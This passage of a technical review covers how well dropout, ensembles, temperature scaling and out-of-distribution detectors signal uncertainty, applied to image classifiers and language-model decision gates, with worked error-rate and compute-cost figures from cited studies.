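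Dropout passes have more in common than ensemble members do because they are all versions of one trained network. But ensemble members can still make the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues describe feature collapse, in which the later layers of a network map unfamiliar inputs to the same internal features as familiar ones. Separately trained networks can each lose the same difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs if that difference never helped to tell the training classes apart.

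*The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2021) first tests dropout on two clusters of points in a plane, one for each class. The dropout passes disagreed near the boundary between the classes and agreed almost everywhere else, so the model was confident even in places far from both clusters. The pattern held with up to 10,000 units in a layer, with more layers and at other dropout rates. A Gaussian process, which compares each input with the training data, became uncertain far from the clusters.

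They then trained networks on handwritten zeros and ones and tested them on mixtures of two images,

t · (image of a one) + (1 − t) · (image of a zero),

for t between −1 and 2. Values from 0 to 1 blend the digits, and values outside that range exaggerate one digit while subtracting the other. With 100 passes, dropout was most uncertain near t = 0.5, as it should be, but its uncertainty was low beyond either digit. The Gaussian process was uncertain in both places.

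The ReLU argument predicts this. If the logit gap rises linearly from −8 at t = 0 to 8 at t = 1, it is zero at t = 0.5 and 24 at t = 2. Two Bayesian neural networks behaved like dropout, even though one used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that should approximate the posterior more accurately. A poor approximation to the posterior is therefore not the whole explanation.

The test is a little unfair to dropout, though, because at t = 2 the image is a one at double brightness with a zero subtracted from it, and "one" is arguably still the best answer. Digits the network never saw in training are a better test, and the same dropout network did well on them. Its average entropy was 0.02 for ones and 0.04 for zeros, but between 0.33 and 0.50 for each of the unseen digits, 2 to 9, where the maximum for two classes is 0.69. These are averages, so the network may still have given confident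 answers for some images of unseen digits.

Results were worse when the new classes were more similar to the training classes. Liu and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with dropout after every convolutional layer, and gave it CIFAR-100 images. Averaging 20 dropout passes helped, but many images still got a confident answer, some with confidence above 0.9. Liu and colleagues don't report the share of images that did. They did not test ensembles, but cite earlier work in which deep ensembles also stayed confident far from the training data in a two-dimensional example.

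### Novel classes graded by difficulty

The difference between the results on unseen digits and CIFAR-100 suggests that the choice of novel classes in a single test can make a method look good or bad. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) therefore grades novel classes by difficulty. It evaluates 525 classifiers trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using novel classes from the larger ImageNet-21k collection after removing those that overlap with the training classes.

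They computed each classifier's average confidence on 150 images from every novel class and sorted the classes by that average. They then formed 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from easiest to hardest, and used 50 other images per class to measure the AUROC for distinguishing familiar images from novel ones. The AUROC fell for every classifier as difficulty increased and was close to 0.5 at the hardest level.

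Some of that fall results from the test's design, since the hardest level contains the classes on which the classifier is most confident. But these are real classes and the test images are new, so the result shows that an ordinary classifier can fail to detect a thousand kinds of novel object. An operator can't assume that the novel cases in a particular job will be easy to detect.

Monte Carlo dropout, with 30 passes and predictive entropy as the score, improved on top-class confidence, especially at the easier levels. Part of the gain came from using entropy rather than from the repeated passes. When Galil and colleagues compared dropout with the entropy of a single ordinary pass, dropout was only slightly better at most levels, though a few classifiers gained a lot and a few got worse. The gain over top-class confidence tended to be larger for small networks designed for phones at the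 easier levels and for Vision Transformers at the harder ones.

Galil and colleagues re-sorted the novel classes for each score, so dropout and plain entropy were tested on different images at the same level. This fairly tests each score on its own worst cases, but it is less useful to an operator who wants to know which score would catch more of the same incoming cases.

More accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting novel classes, with a rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.73 at all but the two hardest levels. Among the most accurate fifth, ranking quality on familiar images predicted this ability better than accuracy did, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k also helped, but the novel classes come from that collection, so pretraining had already included labeled images of them. That advantage would not carry over to a disease missing from every dataset.

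Galil and colleagues also found that classifiers with different designs and training can make the same mistake. The viceroy butterfly is not among the 1,000 familiar classes, but it looks very like the monarch, which is. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs, so an ensemble of any of them would usually do the same. Nearly all the novel classes, however, ranked among the easiest for at least one classifier and among the hardest for another. The members of an ensemble of varied designs could therefore disagree about these classes, though the study did not test whether they would.

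### Familiar classes from an unfamiliar source

Shifted inputs are a milder problem than novel classes, because the model can still be right. Ensembles did best on heavily distorted images in the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Musah, Kalaiwo and colleagues (2025) trained a network on one collection of ultrasound images to outline breast tumours, tested it on another collection, and found that uncertainty changed with the source.

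Musah and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true outlines match perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap. The score was 0.49 on the new collection, compared with 0.77 for a network of the same design trained on that collection. They report that predictive entropy and mutual information rose as accuracy fell, and that high values marked unreliable parts of the image. They give uncertainty figures only for the new collection, so the size of the rise is unknown.

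Those figures show that the uncertainty was still much too low. With two classes, a prediction whose stated chance of error is q has an entropy of at least 1.386·q (that is, 2q·log 2). The average entropy therefore puts an upper limit on the error rate that the network's own probabilities imply:

| Method | Average entropy | Highest implied error rate | Actual error rate per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
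| Dropout, 10 passes | 0.009 | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.021 | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Ensemble of 5, each with 3 dropout passes | 0.031 | 2.2% | 4.0% |

Dropout accounted for less than a sixth of its errors, and even the combined method accounted for little more than half. Dropout's ECE of 0.037 looks small only because most pixels are easy background. Tumours cover about 7% of the area, so a network that labelled every pixel as background would be right on about 93% of them.

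The ensemble's entropy was more than twice that of dropout at almost the same accuracy, which fits ensembles' better record on distorted photographs. But higher uncertainty protects patients only if it pushes bad cases past the threshold for review. Musah and colleagues did not refer any images or pixels for review, so the study doesn't show how many bad outlines a gate would have caught.

### What a separate detector adds

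A confidence score indicates which known class fits best. A separate OOD detector measures whether the input resembles the training data at all, and the gate can refer a case that fails either test. Distance-based detectors usually compare features from a network's last layers. One kind measures an input's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training set. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the closest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. Neither has the ReLU problem in the same form, because a feature far from all stored features gets a worse score.

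Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared such detectors with the three standard methods. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and then had to separate its images from house numbers, from 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close relative in CIFAR-10, and from random noise. The table gives the AUROC for each:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class confidence | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
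| The same after temperature scaling | 0.860 | 0.829 | 0.915 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 |
| Ensemble of 5, variance | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| Ray's detector (GOEN) | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 |

On noise, the nearest-neighbour method was almost perfect, while dropout and the ensemble did slightly worse than a single plain network. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble beat the nearest-neighbour method. The plain Mahalanobis detector was not much better than guessing on either set of real images, so using a detector doesn't guarantee an improvement.

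Ray's own detector had the best result in every column. It combines a Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features from an early and a late layer with two other scores, including entropy. A small network trained on examples of unfamiliar images turns these into a single number. Those examples included noise of the kind used in the test, so the perfect score on noise is unsurprising. They also included house numbers, though not the ones in the test, but this seems to have made little difference. In a comparison of two slightly different versions, the one trained with only noise as unfamiliar examples scored 0.922 on house numbers and the one trained with both noise and house numbers scored 0.916, although Ray describes the opposite result in the text.

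The comparison is less fair to the other methods than it appears in the table. The plain network classified only 87.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.0% for dropout and 95.3% for the ensemble. Averaging five networks rarely adds eight points at this level of accuracy, so the plain network probably stopped training too early. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors both relied on that network. The dropout network had a mask only before the last layer, the most limiting placement.

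How a network is trained can matter more than which score is used to detect unfamiliar inputs. When top-class confidence was used to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the AUROC was 0.850 for Hein and colleagues, 0.859 for Ray and 0.958 for Kristiadi and colleagues. That range is wider than the gap between top-class confidence and the best detector in Ray's table.

### What the figures mean for a gate

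A confidence gate with an AUROC of 0.85 can still perform poorly. Hein and colleagues also set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted the novel images that it let through, each of which would be an automated error. The CIFAR-10 network accepted 78% of house numbers and 72% of CIFAR-100 images. A digit network accepted 37% of handwritten letters.

They then retrained the networks to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, and on nearby images chosen to make the network as confident as possible. Roschewitz and colleagues use textures in a similar way, but only to adjust the temperature, whereas this method changes the network's weights. The retrained CIFAR-10 network accepted no noise images and only 12% of house-number images, with no loss of accuracy. Retraining hardly helped with CIFAR-100, whose images are more like those in CIFAR-10, and the network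 still accepted 71% of them.

Whether an extra check is worthwhile depends on this difference and on how often novel cases arrive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are novel and the check refers 5% of the familiar ones, or 495. If the novel cases are as easy to catch as the house numbers, the check stops 88 of them, and about 15% of its referrals prevent an error. If they are like CIFAR-100, it stops 29, and 5.5% of its referrals prevent an error. When an error costs 20 times as much as a referral, a referral is worthwhile if it has at least a 5% chance of preventing an error, so the check barely breaks even in the CIFAR-100 case. If only ten of the 10,000 cases were novel, just 1.7% of referrals would prevent an error even if those cases were as easy to catch as the house numbers. The check would then cost more than it saved, unless it also caught mistakes on familiar cases.

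Distance-based detectors are also limited by the features they use. If a network maps an unknown disease to the same features as a known one, the distance is small and the detector accepts it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for Gaussian processes, which miss an unfamiliar input if their similarity measure places it too close to the training data. Earlier layers may preserve differences that later ones discard. In Ray's tests, adding an early layer raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.899 to 0.916 but left CIFAR-100 at about 0.896. Early layers capture texture and colour, which help to detect a different kind of picture but not a new object in a familiar kind.

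Other detectors adjust the score instead of measuring distance, and their benefit varies just as much. ODIN uses a high temperature and makes a small change to each input that tends to raise the model's confidence. In Galil and colleagues' benchmark, it improved the AUROC of the best Vision Transformer by 0.4% at the easiest level and 9% at the hardest, but lowered it for some other classifiers. The operator has to test the detector with the model that will use it, on novel cases as similar to the training data as any the system is likely to encounter.

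Shifted inputs can cause a detector to refer cases unnecessarily. When a hospital replaces its scanner, every new scan may look unfamiliar, and a sensitive detector would refer them all even if the model still classified most of them correctly. The detector can show that the source has changed, but testing whether the model still works requires labelled scans from the new machine.

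## Tests of language models as automated decision makers

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, whereas an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. To apply a confidence gate to a language model, the operator can pose the decision as a choice between labelled options, such as (A) flag this post or (B) leave it up. The model's probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to one, then serve as the class probabilities.

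### How the three methods carry over

Temperature scaling needs almost no change. The operator divides the difference between the log-probabilities of the two option tokens by a T fitted on labelled decisions. This T changes only the confidence attached to an answer already chosen, unlike the "temperature" setting used in text generation, which controls how random the text is and so affects which answer the model gives.

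Few operators could train a large language model five times, so operators use substitutes for a deep ensemble. They sample several answers from one model and count how many agree, or they compare answers from different developers' models. Repeated sampling is the weaker substitute because every answer comes from the same weights. If the model answers without reasoning first, the share of samples that pick A is only a rough estimate of the probability of the token "A". With five samples and two options, the agreement can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning can differ between samples, and their agreement may add some information beyond that token probability.

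Monte Carlo dropout requires access to the weights, and its Bayesian derivation only covers networks trained with dropout. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) applies it to a small network separate from the language model. The language model acts as a "judge" that grades answers from 1 to 5 and may be too strict or too lenient. The small network learns to correct these grades from pairs of judge scores and reference scores. It runs 40 dropout passes per item, and items whose outputs vary widely across passes go to a person.

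In the version Morandi tested, the network's only input is the judge's score. Two answers that both scored 3.2 therefore get the same spread, apart from random variation, even if the judge was right about one and badly wrong about the other. With 1,500 training pairs, the spread averaged 0.022 points and the error 0.32 points. Morandi tested 200 items, using a formula to generate the judge scores from GPT-4's ratings, and didn't check whether items with a larger spread had larger errors. The experiment gives no evidence that dropout can find a language model's mistakes.

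### Content moderation

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested temperature scaling and referral on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Six open models decided whether to flag each item. Hu fitted T on half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The last two columns give the error rate when every item is automated and when only the most confident half is automated (50% coverage). The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

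| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | Error, all items | Error, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 0.136 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.205 | 0.084 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.255 | 0.120 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.322 | 0.247 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.464 | 0.332 |

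All six models were overconfident, and temperature scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It changed none of their decisions. Because there were only two options, it also could not change the ranking of items by confidence, so the last two columns are the same with and without scaling.

The temperatures are far above the 1 to 2 or so that image classifiers usually need. At T = 5.9, a raw confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.62, and a scaled confidence of 0.95 requires a raw one of about 0.99999997. An operator who sets a threshold of 0.95 on raw token probabilities would therefore automate many answers that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

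Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B had the same expected calibration error (ECE) before temperature scaling and similar values after it, but Qwen's confidence scores were better at ranking wrong decisions below correct ones. When the least confident half of the items went to review, Qwen's error rate fell by two thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items, evidently often with high confidence.

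A language model's answers also depend on the wording of the question, a weakness that ordinary classifiers lack. When Hu swapped the letters for the two options, OLMo's false alarms on a benchmark of moral judgements rose from 3% to 73%, and its misses fell from 80% to 2%. A temperature or threshold is therefore valid only for the exact prompt on which the operator fitted it. It also depends on the mix of cases, and half of Hu's items were harmful, whereas real moderation traffic is usually mostly harmless.

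### When the provider hides token probabilities

Hu also ran gpt-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It was right on 85.6% of the items. Its interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so an operator couldn't fit a temperature in the usual way, and Hu couldn't report its ECE or ranking quality.

One alternative is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. For all six open models, this stated confidence had a lower ECE than the unscaled token probabilities but separated correct answers from errors less well. The ratings are also coarse, so a threshold must accept or refer all cases with the same score together. Agreement among five sampled answers usually separated correct answers from errors even less well than stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-32B, the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.048 with token probabilities, 0.067 with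 stated confidence and 0.115 with sampled agreement.

Sampled answers can still be useful when nothing better is available. In *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort documents by whether legal privilege protects them from disclosure. The model gave ten answers per document, and a document went to an attorney if the entropy of those answers was too high. With 23.7% of documents referred, the share of privileged documents wrongly cleared for release fell from 8.3% to 3.2%. Referring the same number at random would have cut it only to about 6.4%, so the entropy did pick out risky documents.

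The size of the benefit is uncertain. The 5,000 documents were synthetic, and the gated system also discarded and repeated weak reasoning steps, which may account for some of the gain. The paper also reports a recall of 0.74 for the ungated system. If that refers to privileged documents, the system missed 26% of them, which is inconsistent with the 8.3%.

### Coverage at a fixed error rate

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) measured how many decisions a gate can automate with newer models if at most 5% of the automated ones may be wrong. The models included general language models and "decision models", which return a probability for each listed option without writing any text. One task was to match each of 600 virtual assistant requests to one of 150 possible intents. Another consisted of 2,000 workflow decisions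 with two to five options each, such as whether to pay or hold an invoice.

| Model | Requests: accuracy | Requests: coverage at 5% risk | Workflows: accuracy | Workflows: coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 0.913 | 0.93 | 0.732 | 0.13 |
| Kev-9B (decision model) | 0.850 | 0.61 | 0.712 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, token probabilities | 0.912 | 0.86 | 0.733 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-4-31B, token probabilities | 0.940 | 0.98 | 0.742 | 0.28 |
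| Gemma-4-31B, stated probabilities | 0.942 | 0.97 | 0.741 | 0.12 |

On the workflows, Jev, Qwen and Gemma were almost equally accurate, but Qwen could automate about three times as many decisions as Jev. Gemma gave nearly the same answers with both kinds of score, but using its token probabilities more than doubled its coverage. The low coverage on workflows may partly reflect poor labels. The reference answers came from a smaller language model, and when that model answered again, it matched its reference answer only 73.5% of the time.

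Confidence was of little use on four social-science tasks, such as predicting whether an online discussion will turn into a personal attack. No model could automate more than 17% of the decisions at 5% risk, except two models on a task whose dataset they had been trained on.

The coverages in the table use the threshold that worked best on the test cases themselves. Rafe and Das also chose thresholds on separate data, as a real operator must. On the requests, five gates that aimed for 5% had error rates of 4.7%, 5.1%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.9% on new cases, and Jev's gate for workflows had 5.8%. These small misses are expected, because a threshold that only just meets the limit on one sample will exceed it on the next about half the time.

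An operator who needs more certainty can require a statistical guarantee on the error rate. Rafe and Das tested 50 preset thresholds with a binomial test, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for image classifiers. When the error rate had to stay at or below 5% with 90% confidence, Jev's gate could automate only 53% of the requests, compared with 93% without the guarantee, and its actual error rate was 0.9%. On the workflows, the share it could automate fell to 8%. Much of this loss comes from a shortage of labelled cases. With 50 thresholds to test, each threshold's chance of passing by mistake must be at most 0.2%, so even a threshold with no errors needs at least 122 accepted cases to qualify.

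Gemma's token probabilities gave no guaranteed coverage on either task, although they had good results in the table. The model gave its top option a probability of at least 0.999 on 96% of requests, so none of the preset thresholds could separate its safer answers from riskier ones. Recalibration would spread these scores out.

### More options and unknown requests

Some models come with a built-in temperature, which can be wrong for a new task. The developer of Kev-9B had fitted T = 2.30 on questions with few options. On the requests, which had 150 options, this temperature raised ECE from 0.051 to 0.377 because there were more options. Suppose the top option's logit is 8 above every other. At T = 2.30, the confidence is 0.970 with two options but 0.18 with 150, because the other 149 each get a little of the probability. At T = 1, the confidence with 150 options is 0.95.

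Rafe and Das also sent the models 200 requests that matched none of the 150 intents. Jev's confidence separated these from the familiar requests with an AUROC of 0.921, but its gate, with a threshold set for 5% risk on familiar requests, accepted 31% of the unmatched ones. Kev-9B's gate accepted only 1.5% of the unmatched requests, but it automated only 61% of the familiar ones.

With a language model, operators can add "out of scope" to the list of options without retraining. This lowered the share of unknown requests that got through from 31% to 19.5% for Jev and from 16.5% to 3.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. Several smaller models rarely chose the new option, so operators have to test it on the model they use.

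On nearly every task with labelled data, a conventional classifier with under half a billion parameters was the most accurate system. An operator with a stable set of options and enough labels may not need a language model.

### Combining evidence in legal cases

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested whether asking a language model about each piece of evidence and combining the results mathematically gives a better score. The models had to predict from the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases whether the court had found a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each read 200 cases, half of them with a violation, and gave a probability for the whole case and a score for every paragraph. A pipeline then merged the paragraph scores using Bayesian updating and Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that allows for ignorance.

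Merging made the predictions worse. The AUROC for telling violations from non-violations fell from 0.830 to 0.816 for Opus and from 0.851 to 0.783 for GPT-5.5. ECE rose from 0.158 to 0.457 for Opus and from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5. A plain average of the paragraph scores avoided this, with ECEs of 0.160 for Opus and 0.125 for GPT-5.5.

The Bayesian step compares each paragraph's score with the share of violations in the training cases, which was 89.8%. A score of 0.70 favours a violation, but the formula treats it as evidence against one because it is below 0.898. Two such paragraphs lower the probability of a violation from 0.898 to 0.38, and ten lower it almost to zero. Saka writes that the high base rate pulls scores towards the majority outcome, but in the paper's worked example merging moves the result away from that outcome. The example's nine paragraphs have an average score of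 0.79, and merging them gives a probability of 0.12 for a case in which the court found a violation.

Saka argues that merging still makes a better gate without the Dempster–Shafer step, because the merged gate caught 87% of the errors that the system would have made with Opus, compared with 68% for the plain model. But the merged gate caught more errors because it referred more cases. It automated only 21.5% of cases, while the plain gate automated 50.6%. The cases it did automate were also less reliable. Wrong automated decisions made up 4.7% of all cases with the merged gate and 7.3% with the plain one, so the error rate among automated cases was about 22% and 14%, respectively. For GPT-5.5, these error rates were 20% and 12%.

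The paper's best-known result, a gate that automates 14% of cases with 96.8% accuracy, comes from a test on 1,000 cases in which a word-frequency classifier, not a language model, scored the paragraphs. Always predicting a violation would have been correct in 89.8% of those cases. For cases without a violation, the gate's error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 46% of the random splits.

### Whether repeated answers reveal mistakes

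Many systems treat agreement among a model's sampled answers as a sign that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 sampled answers, 50 for each run of a question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the runs. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs, compared with 52% of all runs. A gate that required 80% agreement would therefore refer almost a quarter of the questions and hardly reduce the error rate.

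Agreement was more useful for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step. Its majority answer was wrong in 42% of all runs, but in only 28% of runs with at least 80% agreement. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in every test, but the rank correlation never exceeded 0.6. A small follow-up with three Claude models found the same overconfidence in the most capable one, Opus 4.7.

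Ding suspects that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, worsens calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had done so for GPT-4. Post-training may concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. More recent results are mixed. Rafe and Das compared several decision models with the language models they were built from. The further training improved every model's calibration on the workflows but worsened calibration on the task about online discussions. An operator can't infer a current model's calibration from its training history and has to measure it on the task.

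### Whether different models make different mistakes

Models from different developers should be a better check on each other, provided that they don't share their mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If two models accept false claims at rates p_1 and p_2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

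p_1·p_2 + ρ · √(p_1(1 − p_1)) · √(p_2(1 − p_2)).

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%.

The measurements covered 15 open models, and some used small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a more accurate second model may improve a gate more than one that is less similar to the first.

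Adding more models brings little further independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is about

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%.

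All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, so a gate that automated only unanimous answers would still have cut the error rate from 28% to 9%. An error rate of 9% is too high for a decision in which an error costs 20 times as much as a review. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because each item's correct label was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

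*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Averaging usually helps a deep ensemble because its members are about equally good, but when models differ in quality, the weaker ones can outvote the best.

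*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This figure probably overstates their shared mistakes. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical although neither made a mistake.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that for each of 130 GPQA questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. With four options per question, 52 random guessers would almost certainly achieve this too, and a gate has no way to identify which model is right. On MATH-500, where the models had to produce their own answers, 5.2% of the problems were solved by none of the 17 models tested.

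Operators can detect some shared errors without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The check misses every case in which both models accept only the false claim, because without labels this looks the same as agreement on the right answer.

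## What repeated forward passes cost

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles run several forward passes per case, while temperature scaling needs only one. Ovadia and colleagues give formulas for each method's computation and storage. In the table, m is the size of the full network and d is the size of its last layer, counted in arithmetic operations for computation and in stored numbers for storage. The last column assumes 30 dropout passes, five ensemble members and a last layer that takes 1% of the computation.

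| Method | Computation per case | Storage | Example, in ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | m | m | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | m | m | 1 |
| Dropout throughout, S passes | S·m | m | 30 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | m + (S − 1)·d | m | 1.29 |
| Ensemble of M networks | M·m | M·m | 5 |

Fitting a temperature takes one extra forward pass per validation case. With 5,000 validation cases and a million later decisions, that adds 0.005 passes per decision. Dropout needs no extra storage because the software can regenerate the masks from a saved random seed.

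Ovadia and colleagues treat training and running a dropout network as requiring equal computation. This overstates the computation needed for training, which normally uses one mask per example and so takes about as long as training an ordinary network. An ensemble of five networks requires five full training runs.

### Total computation and delay

The passes don't depend on one another, so five ensemble members on five processors can run in about the time of one, although they use about five times the energy. A single graphics processor (GPU) can also run dropout passes together by treating 30 copies of an input, each with its own mask, as one batch. The batch needs only one copy of the weights, but its intermediate results can take up to 30 times as much memory as those of a single pass.

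Batching the passes saves time only if a single pass leaves part of the processor idle, as small networks often do. *TabPack* (2026) stacked 64 small networks into one and found this far more efficient than running them in turn or as parallel processes. Larger models can fill a GPU by themselves. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) tested a method that uses 64 to 256 sampled predictions of where pedestrians will walk. The delay grew with the number of samples, even with all of them in one GPU call. Pedestrians keep moving during the computation, so a longer delay leaves a robot acting on older observations.

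Adding GPUs can reduce the time that repeated passes take. In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave each GPU its own share of the samples and found near-perfect scaling when the number of GPUs grew with the number of samples. They tested training, in which the GPUs must also combine their weight updates after every batch, whereas a gate in service only has to average a few probabilities.

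### Sampling error near the threshold

If confidence varies between dropout passes with a standard deviation of σ, the average of S passes has a standard error of σ/√S. With σ = 0.2, the standard error is 0.063 after 10 passes and 0.02 after 100.

Suppose a case would have an average confidence of 0.78 over unlimited passes and the threshold is 0.80, so the gate should refer it. With 10 passes, by the normal approximation, the gate automates the case in 38% of runs, and two runs reach opposite decisions 47% of the time. With 100 passes, it still automates the case in 16% of runs. Lowering that rate to 1% would take about 540 passes.

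An operator can make the decisions repeatable by using the same random masks for every case. But the average over ten fixed masks is still typically off by about 0.063, and if it lands above 0.80, the gate automates this case every time. Fixed masks also turn the network into a fixed set of ten smaller networks, so a test on labelled cases measures the exact gate that will run.

### How many passes are enough

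On blurred images, Ovadia and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond about five dropout passes or ensemble members. Ensembles of up to 50 did better still, but five networks gave most of the gain. The arithmetic of averaging predicts this. For independent passes, the expected Brier score is

B_S = B_∞ + V/S,

where B_∞ is the score with unlimited passes and V is the variance of a single pass, summed over the classes. Going from one pass to S therefore achieves a share 1 − 1/S of the possible gain, which is 80% with five passes, 90% with ten and 98% with 50.

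Researchers often use many more passes. Ray used 20, and Ovadia and colleagues used 128 on most tasks. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200, although using 50 or 500 instead made no significant difference to its results. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumours, tried 10 to 100 and treated a number as sufficient once the average uncertainty had nearly stopped changing. Errors on individual cases mostly cancel in an average, so this check can miss unstable decisions near the threshold. Running the gate twice with different random seeds and counting the decisions that change is more informative.

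A gate needs more passes if it uses their spread rather than their average. In *Automated HER2 scoring with uncertainty quantification using lensfree holography and deep learning*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 256 passes on each breast tissue sample. Their score divides the confidence of an ordinary run by the standard deviation over the passes. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from S passes has a relative error of about 1/√(2(S − 1)), or 24% with 10 passes and 4% with 256.

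Mutual information estimated from S passes is also too low by a fraction of roughly 1/S, which is about 20% with five passes and 3% with 30. An operator who gates on mutual information should set the threshold using the same number of passes as the deployed gate.

### Running times on servers

*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) gives times for networks on CIFAR-10:

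| | One network | Dropout, 5 passes | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40.1 s | 41.0 s | 194.5 s |
| Running | 2.8 s | 13.7 s | 13.3 s |

Dropout added 2% to the training time, and both dropout and the ensemble took almost five times as long to run as a single network. The paper's text gives the ensemble's training time as 164.5 seconds, more than four times that of a single network.

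The number of passes doesn't always predict the running time so well. In Maganti's tests on retinal images, five dropout passes took 0.24 seconds and 30 took 1.42. Ten passes kept 99.8% of the AUROC of 30 in a third of the time. The time rose in proportion to the number of passes, although the network had dropout only before its last layer. The software apparently recomputed the earlier layers on each pass, and storing their output could have made 30 passes take little longer than one. The ensemble of five networks took 3.90 seconds, 16 times as long as five dropout passes. Both methods run a network five times, so the difference probably also comes from the software, for example from loading each network.

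*Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) compared models that predict the energies of atoms and the forces between them. Five ensemble members took 0.03 seconds on the test set, while Bayesian networks with 20 samples took 0.64 to 0.71 seconds, which is more than 20 times as long for four times as many passes.

Shen and colleagues' ensemble of five networks took about 0.4 seconds per tissue sample. At the same rate per pass, running 256 dropout passes one after another would take about 20 seconds. That delay would probably be acceptable in a pathology laboratory, but it would be too long for a self-driving car.

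### Energy on small devices

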